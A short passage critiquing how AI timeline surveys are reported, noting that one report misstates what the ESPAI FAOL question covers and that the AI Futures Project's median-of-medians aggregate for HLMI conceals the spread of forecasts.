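Even a report that gives both ESPAI dates can mislead readers about what they mean. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) states that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey question excludes adoption. A reader would conclude that researchers expect employers to take about 70 years to adopt the technology, but the survey did not ask how long adoption would take.

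Some surveys publish no measure of spread. The aggregate forecast in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* is the median of the forecasters' medians. In the previous round, this was 2030 for HLMI, which the project defines as AI better than humans at every cognitive task. The result would be the same if every forecaster were certain of 2030, or if just under half expected HLMI in 2027, one expected it in 2030, and the rest gave dates spread over the following century.
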